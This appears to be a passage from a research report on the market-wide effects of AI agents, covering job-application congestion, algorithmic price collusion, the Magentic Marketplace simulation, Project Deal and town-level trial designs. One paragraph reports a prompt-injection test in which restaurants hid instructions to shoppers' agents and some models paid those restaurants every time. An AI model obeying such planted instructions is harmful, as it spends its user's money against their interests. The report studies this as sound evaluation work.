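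A Greenpeace campaigner quoted in the World Economic Forum article thought people had "probably lost ten years" by worrying about nanotechnology as a whole instead of finding out which materials were dangerous. In support, the article notes that the usual limit of 100 nanometers is a poor guide to whether a material is harmful. Hansen and colleagues also complained of delay, but they blamed governments that kept asking for more research. Both explanations fit the case of long nanotubes, where progress required a specific question and then someone willing to act on the answer.

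### Crediting foresight

It is hard to show afterward that a successful warning was right, because the people who heeded it prevented the harm it predicted. Suppose 100 factories handle long nanotubes, and without precautions workers in one factory out of ten would develop lung disease. After a warning, 90 factories install filters that prevent the disease completely. We would then expect sick workers in one factory instead of ten.

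An observer who sees disease in one factory out of 100 could easily conclude that the warning overstated the risk tenfold. Comparing factories with and without filters would be better, but a single case among those without filters might be chance. As more factories install filters in response to the warning, less evidence remains to support it.

Few workers exposed to nanotubes have become ill, but this does not yet show either that the warning was false or that the precautions worked. The filters may have protected the workers, or nanotubes may be nearly harmless and the filters unnecessary. It may also be too early to tell, because mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, typically appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. If nanotubes cause similar diseases, workers who inhaled them in 2005 might only now be starting to fall ill.

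No country can serve as a comparison either, because the United States, several European countries and parts of East Asia all funded research on nanotechnology's risks, and their companies sold to one another. Nobody can observe how the American nanotechnology industry would have developed without the 2003 Act. Genetically modified crops are a poor substitute because they differ from nanotechnology in too many ways, including their effect on farmers and the number of organized opponents they faced from the start.

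AI agents offer a better opportunity, because a developer can give different versions to different places. In the booking example, a company could choose 20 of 40 cities at random and limit its agents there to holding one table. If cancellations and deposits then rose only in the other 20 cities, the company would have good evidence that the warning was right and the limit worked. A restaurant chain with a single national policy on deposits would blur the comparison, so the company would have to look mainly at independent restaurants. It would also have to accept the predicted harm in the cities without the limit until the trial ended.

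## Theory and simulation of many interacting agents

A trial in 40 cities can begin only after a company has released its agent. Researchers can use arithmetic and computer simulation to study interaction effects before the release and without harming anyone.

### From one applicant to a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and each sends 10 applications. Employers receive 10,000 applications and make 100 offers. Each application therefore has a 1 percent chance of success, and each person can expect 0.1 offers.

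One applicant then gets an agent that applies for all 100 jobs. The total rises only to 10,090 applications, so this applicant can expect 100 × 100 / 10,090, or about 0.99 offers. The chance of at least one offer rises from about 10 percent to about 63 percent. It stays well below 99 percent because the average includes cases with two or three offers. The other 999 people each lose less than 1 percent of their previous chances, too little for anyone to notice. A developer who tested the agent with one customer would find a large benefit and no harm.

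The benefit shrinks as more people get agents.

| Applicants with agents | Applications sent | Expected offers with an agent | Expected offers without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,090 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 19,000 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| 500 | 55,000 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.10 | – |

At every stage, people with agents do ten times better than people without, so everyone has a reason to get one. Once everyone has one, each person can again expect 0.1 offers, but employers have ten times as much to read, which at three minutes per application takes 5,000 hours instead of 500. The transition is worst for people who hold out. When half the applicants use agents, the other half have lost more than 80 percent of their original chances, but agent users surveyed at that point would still say they were satisfied.

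The calculation assumes that every application has the same odds, that each job leads to one offer, and that the number of jobs stays at 100. Relaxing the first two assumptions could change who gets hired, but there would still be 100 jobs. If agents were good at finding suitable vacancies, the extra applications would improve the matches between people and jobs. About five of the 100 offers would go to people who already had an offer, so real employers would then approach somebody else.

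### When employers use agents too

Employers could use agents to read the applications. At one cent per application, screening all 100,000 would cost $1,000. Applicants could still expect only 0.1 offers each, but different people might get the offers, depending on how much an application still reveals about its sender.

*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its model, an employer sees each applicant's credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from letters and assignments. Applicants can inflate these materials, some more easily than others. As that difference grows, the best hiring rule gets closer to ignoring the letters and assignments and choosing by credentials and history alone.

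AI makes rankings of candidates less reliable because people differ in how well they use it, not because of their average skill. Suppose an employer scores application letters, and without AI a strong candidate's letter would score 10 points more than a weak candidate's. If AI adds 50 points to both, the strong candidate still comes first. If it adds anywhere from 0 to 50 points, depending on how well each person uses it, the ranking mostly reflects skill with AI.

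Qian and Yu propose two hiring tracks as a remedy. In the first, the employer hires people with strong records directly, without asking for letters or assignments. In the second, some of the other applicants may submit demanding work to compete for the few remaining places. The result depends on the assumption that, among people with similar records, skill with AI is unrelated to skill at the job. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which would make the application materials misleading in a different way.

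They also describe a related model by Ashlagi and colleagues (2026), in which a company relies more on experience as applications become less informative, and so turns away good beginners. A fairly cheap intermediate test can give those beginners another chance. Both models support part of the hypothetical chain in the first section, where employers stopped trusting letters and people without connections lost out. Field studies already suggest that employers value tailored letters less than they used to.

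Employers' agents can also interfere with one another. If 100 companies use the same scoring software and each makes its first offer to the top candidate, the candidate can take only one job and the other 99 companies have to start again. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines a version of this problem in which companies choose whom to interview, and shows that companies and applicants both benefit when companies take the competition into account and pursue less sought-after people. Telling companies how much competition there is for each applicant helps them do so.

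### Congestion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the broadest account of how agents can harm people through their interactions. It sorts the failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. It also covers seven conditions that make such failures more likely, including information that only some agents have and pressure to outperform rivals.

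The job example is a case of conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, which covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for the others. Economists call this kind of conflict congestion. Each user takes a little of something limited, such as an employer's attention, and ignores the harm to others. Their own example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can decide later. The assistant has not malfunctioned, and a more capable one would do the same thing faster.

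Agents may also do badly when they can see the shared resource running out. Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which groups of language-model agents managed a fishery, a pasture or industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing 54 percent of the time. Current models may do better, since the task mainly requires foresight. But more foresight would not help the job applicants, because each still does better by sending more applications.

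Someone therefore has to change the incentives. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect online platforms to introduce fees or limits on actions that agents have made almost effortless. A limit of 10 applications per person would restore the original situation exactly, provided the job site could verify that each account belonged to a different person. A fee of $5 per application would bring the cost of applying for 10 jobs to $50, and for all 100 jobs to $500. The fee would discourage mass applications, but it would discourage poor applicants most.

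### Copies of one model

People make different mistakes when they shop, and many of those mistakes cancel out. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that the same holds for agents only if their errors are independent and not biased in one direction. Suppose 10,000 agents each buy a kettle, and one in ten picks the wrong model. If the 1,000 errors are spread evenly across ten manufacturers, each gets about 100 undeserved sales. If all the agents run on one AI model that favors a certain brand, that manufacturer gets all 1,000. It may then raise its prices, and rivals may copy a kettle that nobody prefers.

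Testing one agent would show a 10% error rate in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to compare the errors of many agents, including agents from different companies that rent the same underlying model.

Shared behavior can also cause sudden failures. On May 6, 2010, US stocks lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues note that automated traders are widely thought to have worsened this "flash crash," though they did not cause it. They warn that many programs reacting to the same signal in the same way may all try to sell at once.

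More variety among agents can make coordination worse. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, which require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an ambulance. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. A regulator who demanded more diverse models would therefore help in settings such as share trading, where agents need to differ about what to sell, but do harm in settings such as driving, where they need to follow the same convention.

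### Collusion

The best field evidence for an interaction effect comes from German gas stations. Many began using pricing software in 2017, and Stephanie Assad and colleagues later compared their profit margins. According to Hammond and colleagues, margins rose by 9 percent at stations with local competition and by 28 percent in markets with two stations. In those two-station markets, Assad's team found the increase only where both stations had adopted the software, so a trial at one station would have found no increase.

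The programs can arrive at high prices without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude. When one program cuts its price, its rival may immediately do the same, so both earn less and the first program learns to keep its price high. Hadfield and Koh describe a second explanation, in which a program tries low prices a few times, gets poor results partly by chance, and never tries them again. The difference matters for policy because forcing programs to keep experimenting lowers prices in simulations where the second explanation applies.

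Assad and colleagues had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from changes in how often and how quickly prices moved. Their result is still stronger evidence than a simulation because real drivers paid the higher prices. The software was fairly simple, but researchers have since found that language models can also settle on high prices in laboratory markets.

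### Arms races

When one side's agents improve, the other side has a reason to respond, and both may end up spending more for the same result. Shahidi and colleagues expect sellers to hide their true prices more cleverly as shopping agents get better at comparing them. Better agents on both sides could then leave shoppers about as well informed as before.

When both sides in a negotiation make their agents tougher to gain an advantage, they can lose a deal that would have benefited both. Hadfield and Koh observe that people have always gained by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree than they are, and that an AI agent's eagerness is easy to adjust. Suppose a sofa is worth $200 to its seller and $300 to a buyer, so a sale creates $100 of value to share. If only the seller's agent insists on $80 of it, the buyer still gains $20 and accepts. If both agents insist on $80, they can't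 agree and the $100 is lost.

Hadfield and Koh also describe interaction effects that help consumers. For example, agents that choose imperfectly can change demand so that sellers lower their prices, and consumers may save more than they lose from the agents' mistakes. Theory can therefore identify mechanisms and the conditions they require, but it often can't establish whether the overall effect is good or bad. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, argue that the outcome depends partly on design, and propose auctions in which agents compete for scarce resources on fair terms.

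### A simulated market

In October 2025, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, presented an open-source simulation in which AI agents trade with one another. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. One set of agents represented customers and another represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. In the restaurant version, a typical customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase had four steps:

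1. The customer's agent searches a directory, which returns a list of restaurants.
2. It sends messages to some of them to ask about their menus, prices and amenities.
3. A restaurant's agent replies with a proposal that lists items and a price.
4. The customer's agent pays for the proposal it prefers.

The team measured success by consumer welfare, the value customers received minus the price they paid. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. If an order costs $20 on average, it is worth $40 to the customer, so an agent that gets everything for $18 earns 40 − 18 = $22. An agent that pays $18 at a restaurant without the required live music loses $18. The market's score is the total for all customers. Restaurants' profits do not count, so a price cut improves the score even if it only moves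 money from a restaurant to a diner.

The researchers tested six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. They also tested three smaller open models, one from OpenAI and two from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, they calculated how well customers would have done by choosing at random among restaurants with the right dishes, by picking the cheapest of these without checking amenities, and by always making the best possible choice.

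With ordinary search, the commercial models did better than both simple rules. When the researchers instead gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible score. The agents were good at asking questions and comparing a few sensible options, but had more trouble finding those options.

### More choices, worse results

The team next varied the number of search results from 3 to 100, keeping the market at 100 customers and 300 restaurants. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a summary on the company's website, gives approximate scores. The best possible score was about 2,200.

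| Model | Score with 3 results | Score with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

The summary's text gives GPT-5's lower score as 1,400, but its chart and the 44 percent decline reported by Bansal and colleagues both suggest about 1,100. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, so it may have done worse than a customer's agent would in practice.

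Bansal and colleagues wrote in their abstract that performance "degrades sharply with scale". The scores fell because each agent had a longer list to deal with, so the decline is evidence about the limits of individual agents, not about what happens when more customers or restaurants join a market. A developer could have found much of this decline by testing one customer's agent with a long list.

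### Speed against quality

The second main result is that agents favored proposals that arrived earlier. They accepted the first of three proposals between 60 and 100 percent of the time and rarely accepted the third. The researchers describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but it was smaller in at least one case. GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

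The exact ratios are uncertain because the sample seems small. Microsoft's chart shows shares such as 93.3, 86.7 and 6.7 percent, all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model. One more sale for the third restaurant could cut a ratio in half. But the preference is too consistent across models to be chance.

Whether agents chose speed over quality is less clear. In a companion test of whether position in the search results mattered, the three businesses were identical. If the three proposals were also equally good, the customer lost nothing by accepting the first. A clearer test would have the slowest restaurant make the best offer and measure how much better that offer had to be for agents to wait for it.

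The two findings may be connected. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an agent with a long list contacts more unsuitable restaurants, so the first proposal to arrive is more likely to be bad, and the agent accepts it anyway. If real agents behaved this way, restaurants would have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. The simulation could not show this competition over speed because its restaurants did not learn from one purchase to the next.

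The team also let some businesses cheat. They invented awards and reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hid instructions to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these tactics, while GPT-4o and two of the small open models sent all their payments to restaurants that used hidden instructions. So a tactic that fails against one company's agent may still be profitable if enough customers use another company's agent.

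All these models are at least a year old and much weaker than those now on sale. In a later talk on *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal still cited GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, and there seem to be no published results for the leading models of 2026. The simulation is free to use, so anyone could repeat the tests. The bias toward first proposals may be easy to fix, for instance by telling an agent to wait for three offers. The study's method is more worth keeping than its findings about particular models, which are the part most likely to be out of date.

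The experiment has a more basic limit as a study of interaction effects. The researchers designed the orders so that a proposal tailored to one customer would not suit another. Customers therefore had little reason to compete, unlike the thousand applicants for 100 jobs. A study of congestion would have to give each restaurant a fixed number of tables and let the agents hold several at once.

### Simulated people

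Long before language models, researchers simulated societies with programs that followed simple rules. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) describes a recent simulation of a labor market with 300 human job seekers and 25 companies that start with 8 positions each. The AI systems compete for the jobs themselves instead of applying on a person's behalf. The number of meetings between people and vacancies follows a standard formula, 0.6 × √(unemployed people × vacancies), so 100 unemployed people and 16 vacancies produce 24 meetings, each with one application. An AI worker without a job skips this step and applies to five companies in every period.

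Anyone can inspect and change these rules. For example, rerunning the model with AI workers limited to applying to one company per period would show how much of the result depended on their advantage in applying. But agents in such a model can respond only in ways the rules already include. A company can't decide to hire by referral unless a programmer has thought of it.

Language models loosen this restriction because they can respond to situations that nobody wrote a rule for. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford created a virtual town with 25 characters, each run by a language model. They gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. The characters passed on invitations, and five of the 12 invited characters came at the right time. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) argues for using such simulations to evaluate commercial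 AI systems, because the results that matter emerge over many rounds of interaction.

How far to trust a simulation depends on whether the language model plays an AI agent or a person. In Magentic Marketplace, a model played a shopping agent, as it would in a real market, so only the setting and the model's version had to be realistic. When a model plays a restaurant owner, the simulation is informative only if a real owner would have done something similar. Higher-order effects depend on how people respond, for example by introducing deposits or no longer reading letters.

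Small errors in simulating individuals can cause large errors in predicting what a group will do. Hadfield and Koh warn that slight differences between people and AI agents may grow when many of them interact. Suppose each restaurant in a town introduces deposits once a tenth of its neighbors have done so. If 10 percent of the real owners would act without waiting for anyone, deposits spread to the whole town. If only 9 percent of the simulated owners would, the simulation wrongly predicts that deposits spread no further.

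### Comparisons with human data

Researchers have begun to check how well language models imitate people. In 2024 Park's team interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person. The model matched people's answers to a national social survey 69 percent of the time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the team rated the model 85 percent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

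Language models can also predict average results. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the outcomes of 70 survey experiments in the United States. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The model did at least as well on studies that were still unpublished when its training ended, which suggests that it wasn't simply recalling published results.

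Later tests were less encouraging. In 2025 Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins", models that had detailed information about each person, on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the people's, and they varied less. The lower variation matters for the restaurant example because the outcome there depends on the few owners who act first, so a simulated town of average owners might never introduce deposits.

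Yuan Gao and colleagues tested models on a game in which players have to reason about each other. Two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. The best request depends on what the other player will ask for, and on what that player expects the first to ask for. Most of the models and techniques the team tried failed to reproduce the spread of human choices. This failure is more worrying than a few wrong answers about politics, because interaction effects depend on the same kind of reasoning.

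Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed the field in 2025 and found that many researchers judged their own simulations by whether the behavior looked believable. This is a very weak test, because language models produce believable text almost by design. The party in Park's simulated town looked natural, but that doesn't show that invitations would spread at the same rate among real neighbors.

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues defended the method the same year. They accepted that models are too uniform, carry biases and may reach humanlike answers in ways that humans don't, but thought researchers could reduce these problems. Until then, they recommended simulation for pilot studies and exploration, where somebody will later check the results with people. This use suits anticipation. If simulated restaurant owners start sharing a blacklist of customers who cancel, an analyst can ask real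 owners whether they would do the same. But the simulation would be poor evidence that 40 percent of restaurants will have such a list.

None of these tests followed people while they adapted to a new technology. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of economic forecasts in 1976, arguing that patterns in past behavior may not hold when a new policy changes what people expect. A model trained on what restaurant owners wrote before agents existed may correctly describe how they dealt with no-shows, but the owners' views could change after six months of agents canceling tables. Better models will not completely solve this, because the owners themselves may not yet know what they would do.

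Researchers could still test for it by running the simulation before agents become common in a city, recording how simulated owners respond to rising cancellations, and comparing this with what the real owners do over the next year. The simulation would have to do better than two simple forecasts: that nothing will change, and that owners will do what they did the last time cancellations rose.

### What simulation adds to the nanotechnology methods

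The nanotechnology programs had no good way to vary how many people used a product. Their scenario writers could describe a world in which everyone had a brain implant, but could not compare it with worlds in which 1 percent or half of the population had one. With a simulation, an analyst can set the share of diners who use agents to 1 percent, half, or all, and run each version 100 times. The analyst can also rerun the same town with a limit of one table per diner and compare the results, which people could not do when they tried to judge the programs' warnings.

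Simulation does not replace older methods such as scenario workshops and citizens' forums, because someone still has to decide which agents to include and what they can do. Hammond and colleagues note that a simulation has to be faithful enough to predict something and simple enough to run and analyze, so its designers always leave things out. The older methods are better than the simulation for finding these omissions.

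Agents in Magentic Marketplace can take five actions: search, send a message, send a proposal, pay, and receive messages. A restaurant has no separate action for demanding a deposit, closing its online bookings, or going back to a queue at the door, so the simulation might never produce these responses, however many times it runs. Real owners might think of them within a week. This is a good reason to include people in market experiments, as Anthropic did in Project Deal, where agents traded on behalf of its employees.

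## Market experiments in which agents act for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week market in which agents running on the company's Claude models bought and sold the real belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Unlike a simulated restaurant owner, these employees could lose money in a bad deal and resent it afterward.

### Four copies of one market

In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. These answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without asking anyone for approval.

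Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods.

| Market | Model behind each agent | Did people exchange the goods? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest | Yes |
| B and C | Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal chances | No |
| D | Claude Opus 4.5 | No |

Participants answered a survey before learning which of the four markets was real and how the markets differed. In market A, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One employee's agent bought the same model of snowboard that he already owned. The purchase matched his taste, but the agent had no information that he didn't need another. Forty-six percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

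### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, and they got better prices. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Anthropic estimated that an Opus agent earned a seller $2.68 more for the same item and saved a buyer $2.45. The average price was about $20, so this advantage was about an eighth of the price. Someone who made five deals, which was typical, would have gained about $13.

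Participants got their models at random, so it is reasonable to credit the difference in results to the model rather than to Opus users being better hagglers or owning better things. A survey of customers who had chosen their own agents could not have shown this. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because they cover only items that sold. Anthropic acknowledged that the estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

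Random assignment within a market doesn't show what would happen if everyone upgraded. One buyer who switches from Haiku to Opus saves $2.45. If all buyers and sellers switch, the sellers' gain of $2.68 outweighs the buyers' saving, and by these estimates the average price rises by 23 cents. The extra deals Opus agents made might be a real benefit, or those agents may have reached buyers before other agents did. A fifth market in which everybody had Haiku would have helped show which.

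### Hard bargaining

Some employees told their agents to start with very low offers, and others wanted to seem nice to their coworkers. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, sellers' prices or what buyers paid.

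This is weak evidence that bargaining style doesn't matter. The employees chose their own instructions, so the hard bargainers may have differed from the others in more than their asking prices. The estimate for buyers also has a margin of error of about $4 either way, judging from the reported p-value, so the experiment might have missed a saving from aggressive bargaining as large as the saving from using Opus.

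Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel published in September, tested the effect of instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the outcome of negotiations more than the instructions did. The markets fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its user's on 61 percent of pairs. Anthropic called this surprisingly good, but random guessing would get 50 percent.

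### Did anyone notice?

The Project Deal survey asked people to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. People also ranked their results in the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

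The fairness ratings support this conclusion better than the rankings do. In the rankings, 17 of 28 participants (61 percent) preferred Opus. Even if 61 percent of all such people did, a sample of 28 would give a statistically significant result only about one time in six. On the other hand, participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered. Ordinary customers would see only their own deals and would find it even harder to tell the difference.

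### Colleagues for a week

The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues they would see again, and they probably trusted the agents more than most customers would. The experiment lasted a week, which gave them no chance to avoid an agent that had overcharged them. All the agents ran on two models from one company, whose best models are now much more capable.

The market also had no businesses. A shop with thousands of sales can test 50 descriptions to see which one attracts agents, but an employee selling one snowboard can't. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports experiments on consumer choice, warns that agents' decisions are "easily bent by superficial cues". Shops have a strong reason to find those cues, and their efforts could change the market more than the difference between two models did.

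### Playbooks for selling a used car

University researchers Imas, Lee and Misra came to nearly the opposite conclusion about instructions in *Agentic Interactions*. They asked people to write "strategic playbooks" for agents that would negotiate over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a price of $20,500 gave the seller $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything. Each person wrote one playbook for buying and one for selling, and could test them in simulation as often as they liked. The researchers paid each person a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 that their two agents gained on average.

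Everyone had the same goal, so the results could not differ because people wanted different things. Yet results varied at least as much when agents negotiated as when people negotiated with each other directly. Personal characteristics explained about 17 percent of the variation, and a numerical summary of the instructions' text explained 63 percent. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

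The two results may be compatible. The car negotiators were paid to write and test detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees answered an interviewer's questions for a few minutes. Having Claude conduct every interview may have reduced the effect of differences in how well people give instructions. If so, developers could reduce the advantage of fluent users by having agents interview people, but people who can afford a better model would keep their advantage. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that people who can run more agents also have an advantage.

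### Agents that helped other players

An agent can be skilled without making anyone else worse off. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. The chips were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI. An "Advisor" suggested offers, a "Coach" commented on the player's own offers, and a "Delegate" made offers on the player's behalf.

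Of the participants, 44 percent liked the Advisor best and only 19 percent the Delegate. But groups with access to the Delegate were the only ones that did significantly better than without AI. People often changed or ignored good suggestions from the other two. The Delegate also raised the gains of players who acted without help by 21.6 percent, because it proposed trades that benefited both sides. This figure is less certain than the others because players chose when to delegate.

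These findings complicate the demand for approval buttons that participants made at Stanford's forum. In the chip game, reviewing the AI's offers cost people money. However, players knew exactly what each chip was worth to them. In a real purchase, the user may know something that the agent doesn't, and a request for approval would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard.

### Losses that produce no complaints

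Customers who get a bad deal usually complain or go elsewhere. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that companies learn from these two responses that something is wrong. If Anthropic's finding holds in larger markets, people with weak agents will do neither, because they won't notice the bad deal. The estimate that buyers saved $2.45 was based on 782 deals and still had a margin of error of about $2, so nobody could detect such a difference from five purchases of their own.

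Several higher-order effects could follow. The developer of a weak agent would receive few complaints, and so have little reason to improve its bargaining. A seller who learned to recognize the agent could quote it higher prices, and its users would still think they had paid a fair price. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right, but people who don't know they have lost money will not try.

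An organization may be able to measure a loss that no single customer can see. A consumer magazine, for example, could send two agents to buy the same hundred products and publish the difference, though this would mostly help readers who can afford the better agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two other remedies, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Such credentials would protect Haiku users from Opus agents, but in Anthropic's mixed markets they would also have cut each person's possible trading partners roughly in half.

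### Why randomizing individuals misleads

The largest of these experiments tested an AI that acted for the employer in hiring. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 67,056 job applications to different kinds of interview, usually with either an AI voice interviewer or a human one. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer, and 18 percent more of them started work and stayed at least a month. People made the final hiring decisions.

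AI interviews for everyone might not produce 12 percent more jobs, because the number of vacancies may be fixed, as it was for the thousand applicants in the previous section. If applicants interviewed by AI get 53 of 100 jobs and an equally large group interviewed by humans gets 47, the AI group has done about 13 percent better, much as in the study, but the employer has created no extra jobs. An employer that hires every qualified applicant might hire more people, but we can't tell these cases apart by comparing individuals.

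Statisticians call this problem interference, because one person's treatment changes another person's result. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) measured it on Airbnb. The company raised its fee on some listings and lowered it on others. Some guests passed over a home with a high fee and booked a similar one with a low fee. Each of these guests counted as a loss for the high-fee group and a gain for the low-fee group, so the comparison exaggerated how many bookings Airbnb would lose by raising all its fees.

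To measure this interference, the team grouped listings that guests tended to view in the same search. In a random quarter of these clusters, it assigned fees to each listing separately. In the rest, it gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment. Comparing the two methods showed that interference accounted for almost a third of the effect measured when fees were assigned separately. The true share is probably higher, since some guests compare listings from different clusters. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an older eBay auction experiment in which interference made the estimate wrong by a factor of two.

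### A trial in whole towns

A longer trial of shopping agents could use towns as the clusters. Researchers might choose 60 towns with busy local markets in used goods and record prices and sales for three months. They would then offer no agents in 20 towns, free agents to a random quarter of adults in another 20, and free agents to three-quarters of adults in the last 20. The trial should run for at least a year so sellers have time to respond.

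| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| People offered an agent and their neighbors without an offer | The private advantage of an agent |
| People without an offer in towns with and without free agents | Harm or benefit to bystanders |
| People offered an agent in the quarter and three-quarter towns | Whether the advantage shrinks as agents spread |
| All residents of the three-quarter towns and all residents of towns without free agents | The overall effect |

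In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues used a similar design in 235 local job markets in France. Job counseling helped young graduates find stable work, but partly by reducing the chances of others who did not receive counseling. A trial of agents could also include towns where only buyers get agents, since *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) provides separate tests for spillovers from buyers and from sellers.

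The researchers would need to record what people paid for comparable goods, how often they failed to find what they wanted, and whether sellers raised their asking prices or quoted different prices to different agents. They could also randomly give some users a weaker model and, after six months, tell half of them how much more they had been paying. If only the informed half complained or switched, that would show that the disadvantage had lasted because users did not know about it. If neither half did, publishing comparisons would be a poor remedy.

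Such a trial would be expensive for what it could detect. Sixty towns count as 60 units, however many people live in them. If average prices typically vary by 10 percent between towns, comparing 20 towns with 20 others would reliably detect only a difference of about 9 percent, although using the earlier price records would make smaller differences detectable. Holtz and colleagues' second Airbnb experiment was too small to confirm an interference effect that they estimated at more than half of the measured result. People also shop in neighboring towns, and *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) notes that some interference between clusters typically remains.

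For goods that sellers ship across the country, a platform could randomize product categories instead of towns, which would not work as clusters. It could allow agents for bicycles but not for cameras, for example, because few people who want a bicycle will buy a camera instead. Randomizing entire platforms would capture more of the sellers' responses, including changes to fees and rules, but it would require dozens of comparable platforms. With only two, researchers could not separate the effect of the agents from other differences between the companies.

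## Observed effects of AI tools and agents already in use

Companies have released agents to millions of people without waiting for such a trial. Researchers can still learn from records of what those people do and from the institutions that have to deal with the results.

### How many people use agents

Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer people use it regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people were prompting Muse at least once a week. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that about a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it every day (Сизов, *ШІ Muse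 вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, 2026). If that share applies to all 10 million accounts, Muse has about 2.5 million daily users, less than 1 percent of the two countries' population.

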